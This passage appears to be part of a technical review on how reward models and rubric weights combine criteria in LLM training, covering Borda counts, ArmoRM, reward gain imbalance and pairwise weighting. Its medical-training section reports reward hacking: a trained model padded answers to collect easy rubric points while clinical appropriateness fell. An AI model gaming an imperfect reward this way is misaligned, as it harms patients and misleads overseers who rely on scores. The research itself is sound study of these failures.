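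They illustrate the danger with a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the model learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little reading but could leave a few unable to afford college. The Borda count matches average benefit when raters' tastes vary in the same way for every response, but here they vary much more for answers about the grant. Giving extreme preferences more weight isn't a safe general solution, since a small group could have extreme and harmful preferences.

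The Borda count also never ranks a response below one that every rater likes less. Reward models can lose this property if their scores must be weighted sums of fixed features, according to a theorem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The proof uses two almost identical responses, so the mistake in that example is small. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that giving some comparisons more weight in the loss can restore the property and make the model follow consistent majorities.

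Training a language model on the reward can turn a small difference in reward into the same choice every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that a model trained only to maximise the reward always gives the response with the highest Borda count. In the example, it would always give Y, although 55% of raters prefer X. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps some variety in the responses.

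### Two criteria in one dataset

Hidden context can also be the criterion itself. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains some comparisons that raters judged on helpfulness and others that they judged on harmlessness. A reward model trained on both doesn't know which criterion applied to which pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

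| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the prompts. Nobody had decided how much helpfulness should make up for harm, and the trade-off depended on the mix of labels.

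The remedy in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because the labels for such responses conflict. The cautious version then judges each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which is closer to a minimum rule than to a weighted sum. Using the average of the range instead made things worse, with the harmful answer winning 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from using the low score.

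### Models that score several attributes

Other reward models rate a response on several attributes and then combine the ratings. Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learned them from eight datasets that contain ratings as well as preferred responses. The HelpSteer reward models also learn from ratings on separate attributes. Such models commonly compute the final score as a fixed weighted sum, so anyone with the weights can see the trade-off.

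Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, for instance, and for little when a student asks for help with algebra. ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, a small neural network that reads the prompt and chooses the weights. It isn't a gate in the sense of a veto, because high scores can still make up for low ones. The final score is

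$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted rating on attribute $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight for this prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen to remove the correlation on a reference dataset.

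ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Its extra training data may explain some of this gain. A HelpSteer2 model with more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM scored 89.3.

An auditor can print ArmoRM's 19 ratings and 19 weights for any response, which reveals far more than a single score but doesn't explain the weights. Suppose the gating network gives accuracy, explanation and tone weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one prompt about pasta, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for a slightly different one. If the curt answer rates one point higher on accuracy and one point lower on both explanation and tone, it wins by 0.2 for the first prompt and loses by 0.2 for the second. The auditor can see that the weights changed but can't find a rule that explains why. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on pairwise labels with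 the Bradley-Terry loss, so disagreements between raters can influence the weights undetected.

The 19 printed weights also omit part of verbosity's effect on the score. Multiplying out the formula gives verbosity an extra weight of $-\sum_i g_i(x)\lambda_i$, which changes with the prompt. An auditor who reads only the printed weights could conclude that verbosity never counts against a response.

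*reward-lens* (2026) measures the point in a reward model's layers at which the score difference between two responses reaches half its final size. In a single-score model from Skywork, this consistently happened about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the gating network. Because the comparison covers only two models, other differences between them could also be responsible.

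A newer design builds the score from many more features, each much narrower. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network that breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responds to calculations and programming, for example, and another to privacy and respect. There are too many for people to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and an auditor has to trust those as well as the weights.

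### Estimating the weights from scores

When a reward model returns only one number, researchers can estimate its weights much as they do for LLM judges. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each text in HH-RLHF had certain features, then fitted the regression

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, f_k(t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $r(t_i)$ is the score of text $t_i$, $f_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the effect of the prompt. The weight $\beta_k$ estimates how many points feature $k$ adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

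Researchers compared two versions of a small reward model, one trained with the HH-RLHF dataset and one without. With the dataset, the weight of harmlessness was 2.09 instead of −0.85, and the weight of eloquence was 0.81 instead of 1.40. Training on the human labels reversed the trade-off, so harmlessness counted for more than twice as much as eloquence. The trained model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, but many of these labels may be doubtful, because GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with them too.

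Buyl and colleagues looked only at response pairs where principles conflicted and estimated which principles usually won. Human raters in HH-RLHF gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories and low priority to being helpful. Two reward models trained on their labels learned similar priorities, ordering 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the raters. For language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, where a random order would give about 50%. A reward model can therefore learn the raters' trade-offs without passing them on to the language model it trains. However, the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to judge responses, and the models may apply different priorities when writing their own.

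Verhoeven and colleagues examined how reward models handle exceptions. They marked 84 features in each response. They then trained the same small model on 25 subsets of the data to compare its predictions for a pair when it had seen the label and when it hadn't. The features explained 52% of the variation in its performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in COMMUNITY.

On unseen pairs, the model relied heavily on length and on whether a response complied with the request. When raters had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the model tended to memorise that case instead of learning when brevity or refusal is better. It could therefore appear to handle a trade-off well on its training data but still favour longer responses on new prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these associations don't show what causes a score.

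Some of the preference for length comes from the raters themselves. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of chatbot responses, although the survey of their priorities didn't ask about it. But the average trade-off is a poor guide to individual choices. Weights fitted to first replies predicted which of two later replies a person preferred only 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

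Experiments that change the responses can provide better evidence of what causes a score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes specific behaviours that might explain a score, such as giving supporting details, then adds each behaviour to one response and removes it from another. An explanation passes if the score rises when the behaviour is added and falls when it is removed. This method can also find behaviours that a fixed list of attributes would miss.

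Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's priorities come partly from the language model it is built on, not only from the preference data. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

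Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between words about relationships and words about achievement narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 labelled pairs, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two. One-word answers are a narrow test, but two teams with the same raters and labels could end up with reward models that resolve a conflict differently.

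## Why equal weights do not give equal influence

A criterion's stated weight in a rubric is often a poor guide to its effective weight, or its influence on the final score. Two criteria with equal stated weights can have very different effective weights if the judge is better at telling passes from fails on one of them. Overlapping criteria can give one quality more influence than the rubric's author intended, and several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one.

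### How sharply the judge separates pass from fail

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has two criteria, a correct dose and a reassuring tone, each with a weight of 0.5. The judge scores each criterion with its estimated probability that the answer meets it. Answers with the correct dose average 0.95 on that criterion and the others average 0.05, a gap of 0.9. The judge is much less sure about tone, so reassuring answers average 0.65 on that criterion and the others average 0.35, a gap of 0.3.

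*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this gap the reward gain. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if a response really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's score $D_k$ on that criterion is then

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion, the gain $\Delta_k$ is how much higher the average is for responses that meet it, and the residual $\varepsilon_k$ is how far one particular score lies from the average for its group. Weighting and adding the scores gives

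$$R = \sum_k w_k a_k + \sum_k w_k \Delta_k Y_k + \sum_k w_k \varepsilon_k$$

The first sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't affect the ranking. Meeting criterion $k$ therefore adds $w_k \Delta_k$ to the total on average, rather than $w_k$.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Gain | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Reassuring tone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

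The dose counts three times as much as the tone. To give them equal influence, the author would have to set the weights at 0.25 for the dose and 0.75 for the tone. Here the imbalance favours the criterion most people would care about more, but it can easily go the other way. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* points out that judges tend to find formatting easy to check and helpfulness hard. Formatting may therefore have the larger gain.

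Switching to pass/fail scores doesn't solve the problem. The gain is then the share of satisfactory responses the judge passes minus the share of unsatisfactory ones it passes. It equals 1 on every criterion only if the judge makes no mistakes. The researchers measured gains for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on PointRubric, a dataset that includes the correct verdict on every criterion. The average gain was 0.71 for both pass/fail scores and probabilities, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Each estimate comes from the responses to a single prompt, so some of that spread is chance.

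### What makes up a score difference

The same equation shows when uneven gains can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose $K$ criteria have equal weights, response $i$ meets $S_i$ of them, and the average gain is $\bar\Delta$. The difference between two responses then has three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residuals}}$$

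The base signal is the lead that response $i$ would have if every criterion had the average gain. The imbalance term is positive if response $i$ meets the criteria with high gains and negative if response $j$ does.

Suppose the medical rubric has a third criterion, a clear layout, which also has a gain of 0.3. One answer has the right tone and layout but the wrong dose, and another has only the right dose. The base signal favours the first answer by 0.17, but the imbalance term is −0.27. Without the residuals, the answer with the correct dose wins by 0.10.

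The paper defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets, so that verdict would count as an error, though most patients would disagree. Its accuracy figures therefore measure how faithfully a method applies equal weighting, not whether the criteria deserve equal weight. By that standard, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the response that met more criteria, and 86.4% when it favoured the response that met fewer.

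### Why equalising the gains makes rankings worse

Exact accuracy, the share of prompts for which the scores put all the responses in the right order, fell from 75.30% to 70.26% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric when researchers tried the obvious remedy. They rescaled the scores on each criterion so that failing responses averaged 0 and passing ones averaged 1, using the correct verdicts, which a grader wouldn't normally have.

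Dividing by the gain also enlarges the residuals. Suppose the judge's scores for dose and tone typically vary by 0.2 around their averages. Rescaling increases this to 0.22 for dose and 0.67 for tone. The judge was bad at assessing tone, and the low gain had kept its mistakes from mattering much. Equalising the gains gives those mistakes three times as much influence as mistakes about dose.

The paper instead proposes dual-center clipping, which limits how much any one criterion can contribute. The method uses raw scores, each of which is the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability for "Yes" to its probability for "No" and so has no upper or lower bound. It needs no labels, only the scores of all responses on all criteria for a given prompt. It pools these scores, splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, and takes the median of each cluster as a limit. It then moves any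 score outside the limits to the nearer one. If the limits are −4 and 6, a score of 15 becomes 6, −5 becomes −4, and 2 stays the same.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 42.1% |

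Clipping helped in all four cases, but replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B helped far more. Nearly all of clipping's benefit came from limiting high scores. Clipping only high scores got 1,004 of the 1,964 rankings exactly right, compared with 1,007 for clipping both high and low scores.

The effect was larger in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and tested it on WritingBench, which scores writing from 10 to 100. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 after training on probabilities and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. Each result after training is an average of three runs.

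A criterion can also have too little influence because its scores are bunched together. Yu and colleagues describe a text-similarity measure that can give both a response with one mistake and a response with ten more than 0.9. They stretch the scores within each group of responses before adding them up. If all the scores are above a passing threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. The minimum of 0.5 prevents a group of good responses from appearing to fail, but the stretching can magnify noise, just as equalising the gains does. If the lowest score is 0.97 and the highest is 0.98, they end up half a point apart.

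### Weighting by certainty

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* instead gives less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure about. In its example, an anxious user asks for help with a job interview. A curt reply beats a warm one by 4/5 to 3/5 because the judge wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone. A lower weight on that doubtful verdict would shrink the curt reply's lead.

To measure certainty, the researchers ask the judge about each criterion in six different wordings. If five of the six answers are "pass", the pass verdict is one sixth short of full agreement. The verdict's weight is roughly the share of about 2,000 judgments with known answers on which the judge was off by at least that much. The researchers then scale the weights for each response to add up to 1.

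A simpler method samples the judge's answer several times and weights each verdict by how often it recurs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, this raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on prompts with precise instructions, but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on RM-Bench, another set of response pairs. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* reports more consistent gains for its own version. But both methods use the judge's certainty as a measure of importance, so if formatting is easier to judge than helpfulness, they will tend to shift influence towards formatting.

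### Overlapping criteria

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that compares two responses. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, and it wins under equal weights because three of the criteria reward that recommendation in slightly different ways.

Overlapping criteria are sometimes worth keeping. Fu and colleagues generate criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and remove only exact duplicates. They argue that when different roles independently produce similar criteria, the repetition may be a sign of importance, which merging the criteria would lose. They also worry that a model asked to merge criteria would introduce its own biases. Repetition is weaker evidence of importance if one model plays every role, since it may then come from the model's habits.

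Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, keep correlated criteria but reduce their weights. Their theory treats each criterion as a noisy vote on which response is better. If $m$ criteria are equally informative and their errors all have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth as much as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. Twenty criteria whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth only about two. The weights come from a formula known as whitening:

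$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between criterion scores, which researchers can estimate from unlabelled responses, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose a rubric has three criteria whose scores vary equally, and two of them correlate at 0.9 with each other but not at all with the third. Whitening gives the overlapping criteria weights of 0.30 each and the third 0.41. The overlapping pair's share of the total weight falls from 67% to 59%, so whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it. Even if the two criteria were practically identical, their share would still be about 59%, whereas merging them into one criterion would reduce it to 50%.

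It can also reduce the weight of criteria that don't overlap in meaning. Accurate answers are often complete as well, so accuracy and completeness scores may be correlated even though the two criteria measure different things. As Yang and colleagues object, the correlations also don't show which criteria are important.

### Minor criteria against an essential one

In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric requires a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a response that names the wrong city but includes the heading and closing scores 2/3, beating a response that correctly says Paris but includes neither, which scores 1/3.

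Yang and colleagues derive the weights from pairwise comparisons of importance. For each pair of criteria, they ask an LLM which one matters more for the prompt, or whether neither does. They ask in both orders and count a preference only if the two answers agree. The more important criterion then gets a fixed ratio over the other. With a ratio of 3, and with the heading and the closing equally important, the comparisons form the matrix

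$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 3 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights $w$ solve $Aw = \lambda w$ for the largest possible $\lambda$, and are scaled to add up to 1. Here correctness has a weight of 0.6 and each of the other criteria has 0.2. Multiplying the matrix $A$ by these weights triples each one, so $\lambda = 3$. The first row gives $0.6 + 3(0.2) + 3(0.2) = 1.8$, and the other rows give 0.6. The correct answer now wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

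Giving correctness three times the weight of each minor criterion works for this rubric but not for a longer one. Correctness would outweigh two minor criteria, tie with three, and be outweighed by four. A gate on correctness would give the right verdict however many minor criteria the author added.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this weakness called failure score retention. It is the largest share of the score that a response can keep if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. For the Paris rubric, it is 67% with equal weights and 40% with the new ones. For a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, it is 95%.

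### Ways to set the weights

Rubric authors often set weights by hand, and they don't always put the most weight on what matters most. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more of the score to less essential criteria. However, the panel that decided what was essential was GPT-5.5 playing five experts, so the human experts may have been right in some of those cases.

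Sensible weights can also fail to have the intended effect. PointRubric officially weights hard criteria at 3 and soft ones at 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used these weights to define the correct ranking, then tested whether scoring with them helped to reproduce it. Compared with equal weights, the official weights raised exact accuracy in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. Uneven gains could explain this, because a hard criterion with a weight of 3 and a gain of 0.3 has the same effective weight, 0.9, as a soft one with a weight of 1 and a gain of 0.9. Weights learned from the labelled rankings did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings.

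Another option is to ask an LLM for the weights, as numbers or as labels such as "essential" and "optional". Yang and colleagues compared several weighting methods on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and pass/fail verdicts, so only the weights differed. With equal weights, the grader picked the preferred response 73.0% of the time on average.

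| Source of the weights | Average gain over equal weights | Range across the six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from an LLM | +0.2 points | −0.9 to +0.8 |
| Importance labels from an LLM, as in Gunjal and colleagues | +1.5 points | +0.1 to +2.6 |
| Correlations, as in Shen and colleagues | +1.7 points | +0.9 to +2.7 |
| Pairwise comparisons of importance | +2.6 points | +1.3 to +4.2 |

Asking about one pair at a time seems to matter. When the researchers put all the pairs into a single question, accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult factual and reasoning problems, fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. The researchers chose the ratio and one other setting separately for each of the six sets, so their method may do worse on new data. With four other judges, the average gain ranged from about 1 to 2.3 points.

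Separate comparisons can contradict one another, so Yang and colleagues check them with a consistency ratio, which is 0 if a single set of weights reproduces every comparison exactly. Suppose an LLM puts accuracy above clarity, clarity above tone, and tone above accuracy, and each preferred criterion is treated as three times as important as the other. No set of weights can match all three comparisons, and the consistency ratio is about 1.15. If the LLM instead puts accuracy above tone, the ranking makes sense, but the consistency ratio is still about 0.12, slightly above the technique's usual limit of 0.1. This is because the first two comparisons imply that accuracy is nine times as important as tone, while the method allows only three. A strict check would therefore reject a sensible ranking.

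When the ratio is too high, the LLM reviews every pair again with its earlier answers and reasons in view, and the new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent. Without this step, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on one set and didn't change on JudgeBench. The check can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong, so a model that always ranks the heading above the correct answer would pass.

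The pairwise method is also expensive. Comparing 10 criteria in both orders takes 90 calls, and computing the weights for one prompt with GPT-4.1 used an average of 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens, depending on the dataset. But the weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so a developer who scores many responses to one prompt has to compute them only once.

Weights can also come from data about outcomes. Bang and colleagues compare the criterion scores of Amazon reviews that received many "helpful" votes with those of reviews that received few, and measure the distance between the two sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat a criterion whose distance is larger than another's by $d$ as $1 + 8d$ times as important, so distances of 0.60 and 0.35 give a ratio of 3. This method put 47% of the weight on length and 35% on expertise and specificity together. An ordinary regression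 put 79% on length and gave expertise and specificity small negative weights, probably because longer reviews tend to show more of both. Scores from Bang and colleagues' method matched the order of the votes better than the regression's did, with a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.38, but Bang and colleagues didn't compare their method with equal weights.

### Weights as training rewards

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with rubric scores as the reward. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B won 16.7% of comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with pairwise weights. The newer Qwen3-4B rose from 42.1% to 43.7% with equal weights and to 46.4% with pairwise weights. These results probably overstate the benefit of pairwise weights, because GPT-4.1 both set those weights and judged the trained models. A model that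 had learned GPT-4.1's weighting of the criteria therefore had an advantage in the test.

Shen and colleagues found that training with weights set by an LLM could give slightly worse results than training with equal weights. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, their Qwen3-4B model scored 81.3% when trained with equal weights, 80.6% with weights from an LLM and 82.8% with weights based on correlations. A Llama model scored 68.6%, 68.0% and 71.1%, in the same order.

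### Are better weights worth the trouble?

These gains are modest, which supports Dawes's argument that exact weights seldom matter much. Other changes to the same graders had much larger effects:

| Study and test | Effect of changing the weights | Effect of another change |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, JudgeBench | Equal to pairwise: 76.2% to 78.3% | A stronger judge: 58.9% to 80.2% |
| Shen and colleagues, JudgeBench | Equal to correlation-based: 70.0% to 73.3% | A better rubric: 42.9% to 70.0% |
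| *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, PointRubric | Equal to official: 81.6% to 80.8% | A stronger judge: 75.8% to 81.6% |

Shen and colleagues got the worse rubric from an LLM that had seen only the prompt. GPT-4o did worse with it than with no rubric at all (55.6%). They got the better one by having the LLM look at sample responses, split broad criteria into narrower ones, and remove criteria that were redundant or favoured a weaker model's answers. Better weights added 3.3 points, or about 12 of the 350 test pairs, so improving the rubric and the judge first is probably a better use of limited time.

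Average accuracy understates how much weights matter, because weights can change the winner only when the criteria conflict. If the weights decide the winner in one pair out of ten, an overall gain of 2.6 points means a gain of 26 points on those pairs.

The weights don't need to be precise to have this effect. In the Paris example, the correct answer wins at any ratio above 2. Yang and colleagues similarly found that accuracy improved substantially once the ratio reached 2 and changed little at higher values.

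## Training a model against a weighted sum or a gated score

A weighted sum can be good enough for grading and still fail as a training reward. In existing answers, important and minor qualities usually occur together, so an answer with a high total is usually a good one. But training changes which answers the model writes. If the minor qualities are easier to produce, the model can learn to add more of them without improving the important ones.

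Suppose a model's answer meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. With positive weights, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising any $p_i$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight to the score, whether the criterion is easy or hard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can add as much as reminding them to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder takes almost none. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises an imperfect reward but gets worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

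### The medical experiment

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with long checklists. The reward was a weighted sum of a judge's pass/fail verdicts. They ran the training with three random seeds, each for 300 steps with eight answers per prompt.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the model for rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate consensus criteria from physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs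 and tested them along the way, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

After training, the model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before. One test message was only "My baby has a fever." The model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't buried in text.

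Judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on the judge, though. When the judge came from the same family as the training judge, the score fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more reliable, since it agreed with physicians on these criteria almost as much as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

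### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether the weighted sum caused the fall, the researchers changed other parts of the training separately. Every row below except the first and last uses the original wording of the criteria:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
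| Groups in which all criteria must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, the paper's own method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged. ProRubric's answers were longer than these (9,800 characters against 6,800) but scored nearly ten points higher.

The new weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into penalties. Yang and colleagues had found that better weights modestly improved both grading and training, but here each criterion was still scored separately, and the model could still collect the easy points.

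Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The worst of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, while the best weighted-sum run scored 28.4. The holistic score and ProRubric recovered slightly more, about 38%, so most of the loss remained under every rule. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model.

The researchers also tried a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The strongest penalty brought appropriateness under the weighted sum back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

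Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did much better, with an appropriateness of 66.3. Each example had the highest rubric score among six candidates, so picking the best of a few answers by score did no visible harm, while hundreds of steps of training towards the score did. The comparison isn't clean, because the example answers may have come from a stronger model. Fine-tuning also hurt performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the 8B model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

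### Why grouping changes the incentive

Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight. The model meets two easy ones with probability 0.9 each and a hard one with probability 0.1. If the outcomes are independent, a weighted sum gives an expected reward of $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.633$. If the group earns credit only when the model meets all three, the expected reward is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$.

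| Improvement | Gain under a weighted sum | Gain when all must hold |
|---|---|---|
| An easy criterion, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| The hard criterion, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.081 |

Under the weighted sum, both improvements pay the same, so the model has no reason to work on the hard criterion. Under grouping, the hard criterion pays nine times as much. In general, if group $k$ has a share $W_k$ of the total weight, the gain per unit of improvement on criterion $i$ is

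$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W_k \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Meeting a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the other criteria in its group are all met. Real criteria aren't independent, because a model that handles one well often handles related ones well too, but the model still has more incentive to meet a criterion when the rest of its group is likely to be met.

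The researchers checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
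| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

An answer scores higher under the weighted sum if it drops the key advice and names an extra item. Grouping removes the credit for the extra item but barely penalizes the missing advice. Its benefit seems to come from giving no credit for easy additions rather than from penalizing serious omissions heavily.

### Failure clauses

ProRubric also adds failure clauses, conditions that cancel all credit for a group of checklist items. Before training, an LLM sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

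One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | Some conditions for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Tests to expect | 36 | Omits CT imaging of both regions |
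| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon |

An ordinary penalty subtracts a fixed number of points, which points earned elsewhere can offset, but a failure clause can't be offset within its group. A failure clause can also forbid behaviour that the checklist doesn't cover, such as delaying urgent care, which is why the answer lost 5.8 points under ProRubric for the needless test.

Removing the clauses had only a small effect on the trained model. Appropriateness fell from 36.8 to 34.5, a smaller difference than the gap between ProRubric's best and worst runs. But some clauses remained, because the removal caught only sentences with certain explicit wording.

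A badly chosen clause can also do harm. In the car accident example, an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking would lose all of the emergency group's 59 points, about a quarter of the total.

The total is still a weighted sum of the groups. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The researchers acknowledge that points from one group can still make up for failure in another, and suggest that this is why ProRubric's answers are still so long.

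### The cost of strict grouping

Strict groups can leave the model with little to learn from. The training algorithm compares the eight answers to each prompt, so if all eight receive the same reward, the rubric provides no training signal. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, all eight answers fail the group about 51% of the time. Under a weighted sum, all eight get the same reward only about 10% of the time.

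When the researchers put the whole checklist into one group, all eight answers received identical rewards on 63% to 66% of the prompts they sampled. Appropriateness was about the same as with several groups, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

Partial credit can reduce the number of identical rewards. A version that gave each group one of four levels instead of a pass or fail scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, almost exactly the same as ProRubric, so the researchers don't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better. None of their successful rewards has the judge score a single criterion on its own and add that score to the total.

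### Prerequisites

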